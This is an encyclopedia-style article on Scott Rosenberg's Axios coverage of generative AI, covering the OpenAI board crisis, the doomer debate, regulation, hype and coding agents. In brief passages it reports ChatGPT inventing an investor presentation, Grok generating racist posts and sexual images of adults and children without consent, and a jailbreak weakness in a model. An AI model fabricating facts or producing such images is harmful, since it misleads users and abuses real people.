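# Scott Rosenberg's Axios coverage and commentary on generative AI and its risks

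## Scott Rosenberg's career and his role at Axios

Scott Rosenberg is a journalist and editor who co-founded the online magazine Salon in 1995, wrote two books about software and the web, and ran technology coverage at the news site Axios until late 2025. His last years there coincided with the boom in generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or code after training on large collections of existing material. He wrote about the companies that build it, the dangers some of their founders warn of, and the mistakes their products make. He also edited much of what his colleagues wrote on the same subjects, which makes it harder to tell which opinions are his.

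### Before Axios

Rosenberg reviewed theater and film for about a decade before covering technology for another, according to Grist's *Articles by Scott Rosenberg*. He was working for the San Francisco Examiner in November 1994, when its striking Newspaper Guild members helped put out an online paper, the San Francisco Free Press. He made his first web pages as one of the Free Press's editors. Early the next year he posted a prototype of a one-man web magazine called Kludge, but quickly found that it was more than he could handle alongside a full-time job, as he recounts in *About Scott Rosenberg and this blog*. In fall 1995 he left the Examiner to join David Talbot's team, which published the first issue of Salon that November.

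Rosenberg was Salon's first technology editor and later its managing editor, a job he took just before the dot-com bubble inflated and collapsed. His coverage of the bubble, the Microsoft trial and the fight over the music-sharing service Napster won him a regular following, according to the publisher's biography in Google Play's *Scott Rosenberg*. To make money, Salon tried subscriptions, advertising, memberships and affiliate sales, and memberships worked best. In an interview with the media journalist Simon Owens, published in *How Axios tries to create truly differentiated content*, Rosenberg said the membership program did well in the run-up to the Iraq war, which Salon opposed when much of the media favored it. He said the program peaked at about 80,000 subscribers, who he thought were paying essentially to support the magazine's journalism, and that Salon began to break even around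 2004 or 2005, nine or ten years after it started.

His first book, *Dreaming in Code* (2007), is about software development and why it so often goes wrong. His second, *Say Everything* (2009), is a history of blogging, which he had been doing since 2002. He left Salon in 2007 to write it. Afterwards he founded MediaBugs, a service that let readers report errors in their local news coverage and try to get them corrected, much as programmers log bugs in software. The Knight News Challenge, a grant competition for journalism projects, funded it. From 2011 to 2014 he was executive editor of Grist, a non-profit environmental news site.

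He then wrote for Backchannel, a technology publication that later became part of Wired, and helped edit it in 2017. He was already covering AI that year, five years before ChatGPT made it a daily news topic. For Backchannel, he interviewed the researcher Kate Crawford about the lack of ethics in AI and reported on how the software company Salesforce was using the technology.

### What he wrote and what he edited

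Axios hired Rosenberg as its technology editor in March 2018, Talking Biz News reported. Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen, two founders of Politico, had started the site a year earlier for busy readers who wanted the news in a few bullet points. Rosenberg became managing editor for technology, with a small team split between the West Coast and Washington. He told Owens that much of the work was explaining the tech industry to people in policy and explaining how a federal agency works to people in Silicon Valley.

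OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. The chatbot runs on a large language model, a kind of generative AI that developers train to continue text. Axios soon rearranged its coverage around ChatGPT, and on July 17, 2023, its daily technology newsletter, Login, became AI+. Ina Fried and Ryan Heath were to write it. Axios (2023) thanked Rosenberg for editing the issue that announced the change, and later issues end with similar thanks to him.

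He also wrote steadily. Rosenberg (2026), in *Glaze builds an archive*, put his output at more than 600 articles in "seven or so years", which works out at between one and two a week on top of the editing. (He gave the figure after getting an AI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself in other software or on the internet, to collect the articles from Axios' site for him.)

Credits inside the newsletters identify some of Rosenberg's work. The lead item of AI+ on December 20, 2023, an essay with a puppet-show headline, urges people to stop saying that "AI did this", because people choose what the software does and should answer for it. Axios (2023) credited that argument to Rosenberg and separately thanked him and Megan Morrone for editing the whole issue. Two colleagues wrote the report on Senate hearings below the essay. Occasionally, a later article identifies his work. When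 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, Axios' *The culture clash behind OpenAI's CEO firing* (2023) traced the conflict to a deep cultural rift among AI's creators. Two days later, in Axios' *How tensions over profitability at OpenAI turned into a full-blown crisis* (2023), a colleague attributed that phrase to Rosenberg.

An editing credit is weaker evidence, because it shows only that he worked on the text and presumably thought it fit to publish, not that he would have made the argument the same way. Even an issue he introduced alone can contain a colleague's views. In the July 3, 2025 issue of *Axios AI+*, Rosenberg (2025) told readers he was their only guide for the day, but the lead story was about a colleague, Ryan, who had asked ChatGPT for background on a company's stock-market filing and received figures from an investor presentation that seems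 never to have existed. The comment attached to the story is also Ryan's.

Axios also makes statements as a business, in memos and in columns by its chief executive, VandeHei. Those about AI often directly contradict the views of Rosenberg, who describes himself as largely a sceptic.

### Smart Brevity

Nearly all of this work follows Smart Brevity, Axios' house style of short bulleted articles with fixed labels such as "Why it matters" and "Yes, but". In a 2017 interview that Owens quotes, VandeHei explained the style by saying that nine in ten stories either shouldn't have been written or should have been a tenth of the length. Each newsletter opens with its word count and reading time, usually four or five minutes.

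Axios' *Making things up is AI's Achilles heel* (June 2024) is a fair example of how Axios presents an argument. It covers hallucination, the term for a false statement that a chatbot presents as fact, and its first sentence states that generative AI makes things up. It later lists three possible remedies, one of which is to build chatbots that admit when they aren't sure. A single "Yes, but" line adds that a chatbot would first have to be able to tell when it didn't know something, and that this "is proving an elusive goal". The article doesn't say who has tried this remedy, how far they got or what went wrong, so readers learn which way the writer leans but have no means of checking the claim.

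The article supports its main claim better, explaining that a language model works by guessing the next word and that errors are therefore part of the design. Axios (2024) ran a shorter version in that day's AI+, an issue that Rosenberg and Morrone edited and that names no writer for the item. The shorter version kept the verdict and all three "Yes, but" lines. It cut, among other things, a passage on why the tools suit rough ideas better than trustworthy answers, and the point that their makers can't guarantee the same answer to the same question twice.

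Rosenberg told Owens that he would rather explain too much than too little, because journalists too often write for one another. Axios's short, bulleted format lets him include definitions and background but leaves much less room for evidence. He may qualify a flat opening sentence several bullets later, and the absence of an argument from an item of a few hundred words doesn't show that he had none.

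### Axios' deal with OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit that aimed to responsibly build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can reason and act at or beyond human level across most tasks. On January 15, 2025, while Rosenberg was overseeing Axios's coverage of the company, OpenAI and Axios announced a three-year agreement. According to Axios (2025), OpenAI would pay for new Axios newsrooms in Pittsburgh, Kansas City, Boulder and Huntsville, Alabama, and give Axios access to its technology. In return, ChatGPT could summarize and quote Axios journalism in its answers, with credit and links.

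Neither that report nor the announcement that OpenAI (2025) published the same day mentioned model training. The fullest account of the terms came more than a year and a half later, in the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR) article *Axios Wants to Save Local News with AI* (2026). Axios lets OpenAI train its models on Axios's free-to-read coverage, and Axios staff get free credits for OpenAI's business tools. The companies added nine newsletters in 2026, bringing the number that OpenAI backs to thirteen. They won't disclose how much OpenAI is paying or whether the contract stops Axios from suing. VandeHei had told Nieman Lab for *OpenAI will fund four Axios Local newsrooms* (2025) that nothing Axios did depended on OpenAI. His chief operating officer, Allison Murphy, later told CJR that the money covers the start-up of the new markets, including staff, which is hard to reconcile with his claim.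 His claim may still be true of the national technology desk, where Rosenberg worked.

CJR found that Axios leaves its deal with OpenAI out of most of its coverage of the company, but mentions it when a story is explicitly about media deals. Individual articles fit this pattern. In *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026), a story on the company's grants to journalism, Axios lists its own agreement among the others. The July 2025 AI+ story about the invented investor presentation concerns an OpenAI product and quotes an OpenAI spokesperson, but doesn't mention the deal.

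That same story is also unflattering to OpenAI, as it includes Altman's acknowledgement that the company's top reasoning model hallucinated more than the one before it. CJR also notes that Axios kept reporting serious allegations against OpenAI, including ChatGPT's alleged role in teenagers' suicides. These examples show no sign that the money softened the coverage, though they are too few to rule out quieter effects, such as stories nobody pitched. One Axios employee told CJR anonymously that the lack of openness had contributed to unease among reporters. VandeHei answered that the contract doesn't mention editorial independence because both sides took it for granted, and that readers can judge for themselves whether the coverage is biased. His second point is weak because many stories don't mention the money, which readers would need to know about to judge.

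Roughly 25 months of Rosenberg's work at Axios fell between ChatGPT's release and the deal, and at most ten and a half months came after it, so most of what he wrote there about generative AI predates the deal. The talks began earlier, in late 2023, when VandeHei first discussed AI's effect on the media with several AI companies and their leaders, including Altman. Nothing public connects Rosenberg with the negotiations.

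VandeHei's growing enthusiasm for AI was a separate pressure. In May 2025, while Rosenberg was still on staff, VandeHei (2025) described in *Axios Finish Line* how the company was preparing for an AI world. By March 2026 he was telling an audience at an OpenAI event that Axios employees had no choice about embracing the technology. In a staff memo that month, published by Axios (2026), the company ranked itself in the top 5% of companies of its size and age outside Silicon Valley for AI use, and said that none of that work was in the journalism itself. But two weeks earlier, in OpenAI's *How Axios uses AI to help deliver high-impact local journalism* (2026), Murphy had said that Axios Local used AI across the whole workflow, "from story creation to editing to distribution". Her example was the Axiomizer, a customised version of ChatGPT that takes a reporter's draft and suggests a sharper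 headline and a clearer "Why it matters". In June VandeHei wrote in Axios' *Confessions of an AI lab rat* (2026) that he would turn to AI over human doctors for a complicated diagnosis.

### Departure and "Our Web"

On December 1, 2025, Rosenberg published his first post in eight years on his personal blog, Wordyard, and announced that he had left Axios. In the post, *Well, hello. It's been a while*, Rosenberg (2025) wrote that he left "mostly" because he was exhausted and wanted to step back from the grind of daily technology news. The post contains no complaint about Axios, its use of AI or OpenAI's money, and reading one into it would be a guess.

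Rosenberg was putting most of his energy into "Our Web", a podcast and newsletter that would tell the history of the web through a series of individual sites. His model is Andrew Hickey's podcast *A History of Rock Music in 500 Songs*, though he has not committed to a number of sites. He hoped to launch the project in 2026. In July his biography still described it as a work in progress, and by mid-August he had not announced a launch on the blog.

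Axios had not yet updated Rosenberg's author page on February 24, when it still listed him as managing editor of technology, overseeing coverage in Silicon Valley and Washington (Axios, 2026). The AI+ newsletter was more up to date. In its February 25 issue, Axios thanked only Megan Morrone for editing.

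## OpenAI's board crisis, the dispute over AI danger, and regulation

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Five days later he was chief executive again, and only one of the four directors who had removed him kept a seat. The day after the firing, Axios published Rosenberg's article on the culture clash, an early attempt to explain why the board fired him.

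### Two cultures in one boardroom

Rosenberg's argument starts from a difference between the researchers who invented AI and the entrepreneurs and venture capitalists who funded it and turned it into products. The researchers, whom he called "scholar-engineers", had deeply held beliefs about both the technology's power and its dangers. The two groups needed each other but worked by different principles.

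OpenAI began as a non-profit aligned with the researchers. Then models trained on huge collections of text and images started to produce results, and the research became much more expensive. In 2019 Altman created a for-profit subsidiary that could take large investments from companies such as Microsoft, while the non-profit's board kept control of it. This made a few directors responsible for both a mission to build AI safely and a business whose backers wanted products.

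Rosenberg, relying on Bloomberg, reported that the board had split, with Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, on one side and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, on the other. Sutskever "may have persuaded" the three outside directors that Altman was releasing AI too fast. Rosenberg hedged nearly all of this. He wrote that nobody yet knew the full story, that the root of the conflict "appears" to lie in Altman's push to commercialize AI, and that the board still hadn't fully explained itself. He reported the board's complaint about candour in one line and drew no conclusions from it.

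By Saturday evening, Axios also knew of an internal memo that attributed the firing to a "breakdown in communications" with the board and ruled out malfeasance. Axios' *What to know about OpenAI after CEO Sam Altman's bombshell firing*, an explainer to which Rosenberg contributed, cites the memo just after repeating his sentence about the root of the conflict almost word for word. Other writers also preferred the broader explanation. Prospect presented the crisis as a debate between people who fear AI and people who want to speed it up, and six months later Moon (2024), in *OpenAI's chief scientist departs months after failed Altman ouster*, still described it as an attempt to remove Altman over safety concerns.

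The staff's reaction doesn't fit the two-cultures account very well. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to quit unless the board resigned, so most of the researchers took the entrepreneur's side. They had a financial reason to. As Axios reported that Monday, almost all of them worked for the for-profit subsidiary and were looking forward to selling shares at a valuation of $86 billion. The board chose Emmett Shear as interim chief executive. He was a self-described doomer (someone who thinks advanced AI may escape human control and destroy humanity), yet he wrote that he wouldn't have taken the job without the board's support for commercializing OpenAI's models.

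The Monday story also slightly changed Rosenberg's claim by placing his "deep cultural rift" inside OpenAI. He had written of a rift among AI's creators generally, a claim that is easier to defend.

### Why the board acted

In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale, whose lawyers had conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. The lawyers found that the board removed Altman because of a loss of trust between the directors and him, not because of concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development. They judged that the board's public statement about his candour accurately described its reasons. They also found that the directors had acted in a hurry, without giving Altman a chance to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

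The review's finding that product safety wasn't the issue calls for some caution, because a committee of the new board commissioned the review, OpenAI released only a summary, and a company that sells AI products benefits from such a finding. But the directors who lost their seats had no such interest, and they gave much the same account under oath when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in spring 2026. Helen Toner testified that there was no single cause but a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, according to CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026). Tasha McCauley said the directors had real doubts about whether they could trust what he told them, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported.

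Sutskever gave the most detailed evidence. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from October 2025, he confirmed that he wrote a 52-page memo for the independent directors and sent it as a disappearing email because he worried that it would leak. On the first page, he accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. He thought the board should fire Altman. So Rosenberg was right that Sutskever had turned the outside directors against Altman, but Sutskever's written case was mainly about honesty and management.

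Sutskever and the outside directors weren't a united safety faction either. A month before the firing, Toner had published an article that criticized OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised its rival Anthropic. He thought publishing it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director and at one point supported removing her from the board.

Safety was still a factor in the crisis, because some of Altman's alleged dishonesty was about safety. OpenAI had an internal panel, the Deployment Safety Board, to review new models before release. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, the former technology chief Mira Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a model to skip the panel. Sutskever's memo had a section on what seems to be the same episode, involving GPT-4 Turbo. Under questioning, he admitted that he didn't know whether the model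 had gone through the review or whether Altman had opposed one. He had taken Murati's word for it and hadn't checked with the executive whose opinion Altman had supposedly misreported.

This part of the case therefore depends heavily on Murati. She now runs a competing start-up, which is a reason for caution, but her evidence wasn't uniformly hostile to Altman. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports that she accused him of deceiving her and others at times, but also said that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. Another former director, Shivon Zilis, testified that the board had been extremely concerned that ChatGPT was released without any communication with the directors. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children,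 so her evidence deserves less weight. If she is right, the board's complaint about ChatGPT concerned both speed and candour.

Sutskever seems to have connected the two. He said that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to safe AGI", according to Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown*, a report on his testimony. According to Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, a summary of a report in The Atlantic, he told three directors that he didn't think Altman should have "the finger on the button for AGI". On this view, a chief executive who misleads the board is more dangerous at a company that may build AGI than at an ordinary one. McCauley made a similar connection in her testimony, saying that doubts about the board's oversight were growing just as the stakes were about to get much higher.

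The trial was poorly suited to settling how much fear of AI had mattered, because Musk's lawyers had every reason to concentrate on Altman's honesty and the judge put existential risk outside the scope of the case. Altman told the court that he was honest and trustworthy. The jury found for OpenAI in May 2026 because Musk had sued too late, so the verdict doesn't show whom the jurors believed.

Rosenberg was probably wrong about the immediate cause and right about the conflict built into the company. The best evidence for that conflict comes from the days after the firing. Sutskever recalled a meeting at which executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that this would go against its mission. Toner answered, in effect, that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever disagreed, at least in those circumstances. Altman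 later described the outcome in a podcast interview that came up at the trial. According to California Insider, he said the board had the legal power to fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called a governance failure of its own.

### "Doomers have lost the AI fight"

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024. That week, Axios' *Doomers have lost the AI fight* declared that the larger argument about AI danger was also over. The article names no writer. It also led the May 16 issue of Axios' *AI+* (2024), which credits Rosenberg only as one of its two editors. The article returns to the themes of his piece on the board crisis, and he may well have written it, but the credits show only that he edited it.

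The article divided the people arguing about AI into doomers, AI ethicists and accelerationists. AI ethicists are critics concerned with present harms, such as software that fools people, spreads lies or makes human bias permanent in institutions. Accelerationists believe AI's benefits are so large that slowing it down would be wrong. The article concluded that the doomers' scenarios looked "increasingly far-fetched", that the dangers ethicists warned about had grown since ChatGPT's release even as the ethicists lost influence or quit, and that accelerationists now controlled much of the industry's money and direction.

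This held up well as a description of OpenAI. Rosie Campbell, who worked on the company's AGI Readiness team, testified at the Musk trial that OpenAI had shifted its focus from research toward products. She was concerned that the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked their predecessors' experience with safety. In late 2024 OpenAI told her it was dissolving her team. It also broke up its Superalignment team, whose job was to keep AI under human control.

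People who warn of a danger can lose influence inside companies and still be right, and the article's writer doesn't quite claim otherwise. He concedes that the catastrophe "could still happen", but calls it far-fetched because the public had become used to the limits and frustrations of existing AI tools. Sutskever feared systems that nobody had built yet. Disappointment with the tools of May 2024 would be decent evidence against anyone who had expected that year's ChatGPT to run out of control, but it is little evidence about future systems, and it becomes weaker each time the tools improve.

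The claim about the ethicists also has little support. The main example is OpenAI's demonstration that week of a chatty voice assistant designed to charm its users, which shows how a harm might arise but not that harms were growing. Later events gave the ethicists better examples. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) lists racist posts, sexual images of adults made without their consent and explicit images of children, all produced by Grok, the chatbot from Musk's AI company. Musk has warned of AI catastrophe for years, so fearing extinction evidently doesn't guarantee that someone cares about ordinary harms.

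Rosenberg's own opinion of the doomers had appeared in February 2024 in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024), a column about AI creators' warnings. The column says that doomers and enthusiasts both believe in AI's gigantic power, and it credits Rosenberg with the point that this belief is self-serving because it puts their own work at the center of the universe. It adds that new technologies tend to be overhyped and then turn out big, "but not as huge as sold", though it isn't clear whether Rosenberg made this point too. It would fit with his complaint in July 2026 that AGI is always two years away.

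His point about self-interest is a good reason to discount what founders say while raising money. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had raised $7.3 billion by then and put the chance that AI could destroy humanity at 10% to 25%. OpenAI's lawyer used a version of the argument against Musk at the trial, implying that his worries about safety grew whenever someone else was in charge. The argument is weaker against Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who gave up a senior job at Google before warning the public. A belief that suits founders can also be correct, and the column itself called the belief in AI's gigantic power "Probably true!"

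The three camps overlap a good deal. Altman signed the 2023 statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and the article says that he can sound like a doomer or an ethicist but "acts like an accelerationist". Shear, in a post quoted by Dazed (2023), called himself a doomer who was basically an accelerationist about everything except building human-level AI. The overlap arises partly because "doomer" and "ethicist" describe what a person fears, while "accelerationist" describes how fast a person wants to go. Somebody can expect terrible danger and still race, perhaps because a rival would otherwise get there first. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) found that many experts who think the leader in advanced AI will dominate everyone else also see a significant chance of catastrophe.

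People's "p(doom)", the probability they give to an AI catastrophe, doesn't sort them into camps either. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) breaks the estimate into several steps, such as whether anyone will build transformative AI and whether humans could control it. A total near 20% can come from someone who has no idea about any of the steps and gives each one a 50% chance. It can also come from someone who is sure such AI is coming and thinks humans probably can't control it, but expects it to be well-disposed towards them. These two people would presumably want quite different things from a government.

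Others announced the doomers' defeat too. The economist Tyler Cowen wrote that people would remember May 2024 as the month the AI safety movement died. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #65*, thought this claim was very badly timed. In August 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, argued that vigorous competition between AI companies was good news that the doomers hadn't expected. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) countered with a reminder from Rosenberg that early leaders can still lose to a company that doesn't exist yet, as the first search engines lost to Google. His warning about the market is fair, but it has no bearing on whether any of the competitors can control what they build.

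The announcements look premature now. In the same month as Sacks's post, Wong (2025) reported in The Atlantic's *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* that the warnings were becoming more panicked and harder to dismiss. In September 2026 a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had earlier worked at OpenAI, spread widely online. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes a panic among people who had just learned that leading researchers routinely estimate the odds of human extinction, and reports that lawmakers and investors were now asking why companies were building the technology at all. Neither the public's boredom in 2024 nor its alarm in 2026 settles whether the doomers are right, but the alarm does show that they had lost only the part of the dispute that took place inside the companies.

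### The building code

The "Doomers" article ends by comparing AI to a house whose foundations are in and whose frame is going up fast "while the government is still trying to pass a building code". The comparison suggests that early decisions will be hard to reverse once the rules arrive. The article notes that doomers and ethicists still had some footholds in Washington, but suggests they were unlikely to catch up with an industry that had chosen to develop first and ask questions later.

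President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the closest thing to a code at the time. It gave the government some oversight of the most advanced AI projects, but Axios' *What's in Biden's AI executive order* (2023) points out that it didn't require licenses or make companies disclose their models' size or the sources of their training data. Axios' *AI+* (2023) credits that assessment to Rosenberg's colleague Ryan Heath, so it isn't evidence of Rosenberg's own views. The building-code line is weak evidence of them at best, because it is unclear who wrote it.

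President Trump later scrapped the order's reporting requirements, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026). But in June 2026 his administration imposed export controls on Anthropic after Amazon flagged a weakness to jailbreaking, or prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Lawfare reported in October that the controls had forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1. An executive order that June had asked companies to voluntarily give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release and had said it created no licensing requirement, but Lawfare's analysis called the result a licensing system in practice.

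The 2024 comparison to a building site left out the possibility that a government would shut the site down before it had a building code. Officials and companies had not agreed on how serious a jailbreak must be to justify intervention, and one person familiar with the dispute told Axios that a shared severity scale might have made the export controls unnecessary.

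## Hype, the AI bubble and what AI can do for software

Rosenberg's objection that doomers share the enthusiasts' belief in AI's gigantic power is part of his wider doubt about the industry's promises. He expressed that doubt most plainly after leaving Axios, in a July 24, 2026 blog post about archiving his old articles. He wrote that he had largely been a sceptic of generative AI since ChatGPT arrived. He complained that AGI is always two years off "no matter when you start", as are superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. He likened the industry's schedule to Elon Musk's promises. He also tries not to let scepticism blind him to real advances, by which he means everyday accomplishments rather than scores on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models.

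This is a reasonable rule for a technology journalist, since companies choose which scores to advertise and a high one may not help anybody with their work. But an everyday test detects a new ability only after somebody has built it into a product that ordinary people can use, and it misses achievements that never become part of everyday life. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, on November 20, 2026. He had found it with Anthropic's AI, Claude. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Mathematicians had failed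 to prove the conjecture for more than 160 years, so the proof is hardly a benchmark trick, but a sceptic who judged AI by its use in everyday tasks wouldn't have expected it.

The complaint about dates is a fair criticism of forecasters who keep moving them, but it is weak evidence about AI itself. Someone who has predicted AGI "in two years" every year since 2023 has a bad record and could still be right this time. The complaint already fits recursive self-improvement poorly. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), the independent evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. The AI was not doing the research alone, and well-specified tasks resemble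 the benchmarks Rosenberg distrusts. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly. Still, AI that noticeably speeds up the development of better AI is an early form of the recursive self-improvement he described as permanently two years away.

### Three meanings of hype

People who call AI "hype" may mean that it doesn't work, that it works but its promoters exaggerate what it will do and how soon, or that it works but investors are paying too much for it. These claims need different evidence, because a company's shares can be far overpriced even if its product is useful.

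Rosenberg mainly accuses promoters of exaggerating. In January 2023 he was closer to saying that the technology didn't work. Axios credited him with arguing that ChatGPT doesn't "know" anything, and so has no standard for judging accuracy and stumbles over common sense. By July 2026 he reported that the tools had failed him "miserably" for a long time, but had kept improving and had finally done what he asked. His view of what AI can do had changed much more than his view of the forecasts.

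He doesn't mention the price of AI companies in that post, although he ran Salon's newsroom through the dot-com bubble and could have drawn many comparisons. In August 2025 he reminded readers that the first search engines lost to Google. That example comes from the same period, but it is about which companies survive, not whether investors are overpaying for all of them.

The desk Rosenberg ran published doubts about the industry's size. Axios' *Generative AI is still a solution in search of a problem* (2024), published that April with no credit to him, collects complaints from people who had tried the tools and found little use for them. The columnist Ezra Klein said that AI wasn't "a sticky habit". The historian Margaret O'Mara compared the industry to the nineteenth-century trade in beaver hats. Beavers were plentiful, so trappers and hatters built a huge business on them. Hatters switched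 to silk, which they could have used all along, only after the animals had nearly died out. By this analogy, companies make large AI models partly because they have the money and the data centers, and expect demand to follow. Molly White, a software engineer and critic of the industry, thought the tools were mildly useful, but not nearly useful enough to support a hundred-billion-dollar industry.

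White's argument combines a judgement about the technology with one about the money, and the judgement about the technology becomes outdated faster. The article gave a reason for caution when it noted that consumers took years to see why they needed a personal computer for anything beyond spreadsheets and games. It also granted that AI was already a great assistant for programmers. It is normal not to know what a technology is for after a year and a half, and that uncertainty is weak evidence of what the technology will be worth.

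A week after Rosenberg announced his departure, Axios reported a more optimistic dot-com comparison from Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chairman. Taylor said there "probably is a bubble", but that good businesses outlast bubbles, as Amazon and Google did when Pets.com and Webvan failed. He may be right, but he has an interest in the comparison because OpenAI expects to be one of the survivors. Even if he is right, most investors could still lose their money.

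In June 2026 Zachary Basu wrote about the subject in *Revenge of the AI bubble*, which Axios (2026) credited to him in its morning newsletter. Basu described three phases in three years: suspicion that AI couldn't reliably automate work, mania once coding agents showed that it could, and then concern about the cost. He listed doomers among the early sceptics, alongside Luddites and people betting on a crash, which is odd because doomers expect AI to become dangerously capable. His best evidence is a survey of 951 large companies by the consultancy Bain, which found savings well below projections even though most of the companies planned to spend more. Bain concluded that the technology had worked but hadn't yet delivered value.

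Basu also reported that on Friday, June 5, the Nasdaq fell 4.2% and an index of chipmakers fell 10.3%. One cause was Broadcom, which announced explosive growth in its AI business but didn't raise its longer-term forecast. The reaction shows that investors had already priced in a lot of optimism, but a single bad day doesn't show that they had overpaid. Basu ended by suggesting that the real bubble may have been the assumption that companies could apply AI indiscriminately and have it pay for itself. That is a claim about inflated expectations, so despite the headline, he and Rosenberg are making much the same complaint.

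### Why software is hard, and what AI changes

Rosenberg studied programmers closely long before ChatGPT, beginning work on *Dreaming in Code* in 2003 and taking leave from Salon in 2005 to write it. The book follows a team led by Mitch Kapor, who had made his fortune with the spreadsheet Lotus 1-2-3, as it tries to build Chandler, a free program for managing email, calendars and notes. Kapor had money, experienced programmers and no shareholders to please. After three years and 4,732 bugs, by the subtitle's count, the team still hadn't finished the program he had imagined.

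Much of the trouble came from deciding what Chandler should be. The team kept reopening basic design questions, and each new answer disrupted work that depended on the old one. Rosenberg argues, roughly, that software is hard to schedule because programmers discover how big the job is by doing it. Hiring more of them may not help, because the newcomers need training and everyone has more people to coordinate with, a problem the computer scientist Fred Brooks described in the 1970s. If this is right, AI that writes code quickly removes only part of the delay.

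Axios' *AI changes the software-making game*, from March 27, 2023, is about the part it does remove. Axios didn't name the writer, but it may well have been Rosenberg. The subject was very much his, and the article ran at the top of that day's Login newsletter, when an unnamed colleague was filling in for Ina Fried.

Axios described the history of programming as a series of "layers of abstraction". A processor follows instructions in binary. Assembly language lets a programmer write short names in place of the binary codes, higher-level languages let one line stand for many such instructions, and graphical interfaces hide the code from users. At each layer, a person writes or clicks something closer to human thinking, and software translates it into the layer below. Programmers had long hoped to add a layer of ordinary English. Previous attempts had disappointed, but Axios thought large language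 models might succeed.

The example was ChatGPT's new plugins, which connected the chatbot to services such as Expedia and OpenTable. To connect two programs, a developer normally has to learn each one's API, the definitions that govern how other software can interact with it. The developer then writes "glue code" to carry requests and answers between them. To make a plugin, a company instead gave ChatGPT a description of its API in English, and the model worked out how to use it. ChatGPT could also draft the description.

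Axios therefore predicted much less demand for the routine work of connecting existing systems, which it called a lot of what developers do. People with a deep understanding of programming would still have to invent new kinds of systems, fix what AI couldn't and set limits on it. Because the models made things up, they would work best as a "copilot" rather than as independent creators.

Axios's own technology department provides a rough test of the 2023 article's predictions. Early in 2026, its chief technology officer, Cox, wrote in *Axios CTO is living your coming AI reality* that one of his best engineers had used teams of AI agents to finish a project in 37 minutes, when a similar one had taken three weeks the year before. Cox said that agents now wrote better code than he could. They do much more than a copilot would, so the 2023 article was too cautious about how much of the work AI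 would take over. Its expectation that people would move from routine work to deciding what to build looks more accurate. Cox now spends his time on what to make rather than how to make it, and thinks the bottleneck is how fast people can absorb change.

The department's job losses are harder to interpret. It shrank from 63 people to 43, and had numbered 90 almost two years earlier. Cox says Axios made the latest cut about six months before he wrote, in anticipation of what AI would be able to do. Because the cut came before the gains he reports, it is evidence of what Axios's managers expected.

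### Agents and productivity

Axios' *The bot population bomb*, published on February 24, 2026, noted that Axios had predicted three years earlier that generative AI would hit the software industry first. Rosenberg may have written this article too, but the evidence is thin. His Axios author page shows the same date but no titles, and he had left nearly three months earlier. The newsletter version doesn't name a writer either.

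The article describes three projects, including Gas Town and OpenClaw, that had persuaded enthusiasts that AI agents could now do real work. Gas Town, by the veteran programmer Steve Yegge, coordinates dozens of coding agents by giving them roles, such as "Mayor" and "Deacon", and having them monitor one another. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people usually run on their own computers and that uses larger models such as ChatGPT or Claude to carry out tasks. According to *Agents Unleashed*, the developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 for tasks such as managing calendars and summarizing email. Security experts worried about giving an agent that much freedom on people's own machines.

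Moltbook, the third project, was a discussion forum for bots that brought the agents to public attention. Axios found the conversations sometimes weird and sometimes boring, much like the human forums the models were trained on. The bots' behaviour was not entirely new. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* points to Smallville, a 2023 experiment in which researchers at Stanford and Google put 25 agents in a simulated town and saw some social dynamics emerge, though only with a lot of prompting. The excitement soon faded. People had manipulated many of Moltbook's most popular posts, and the site filled with spam.

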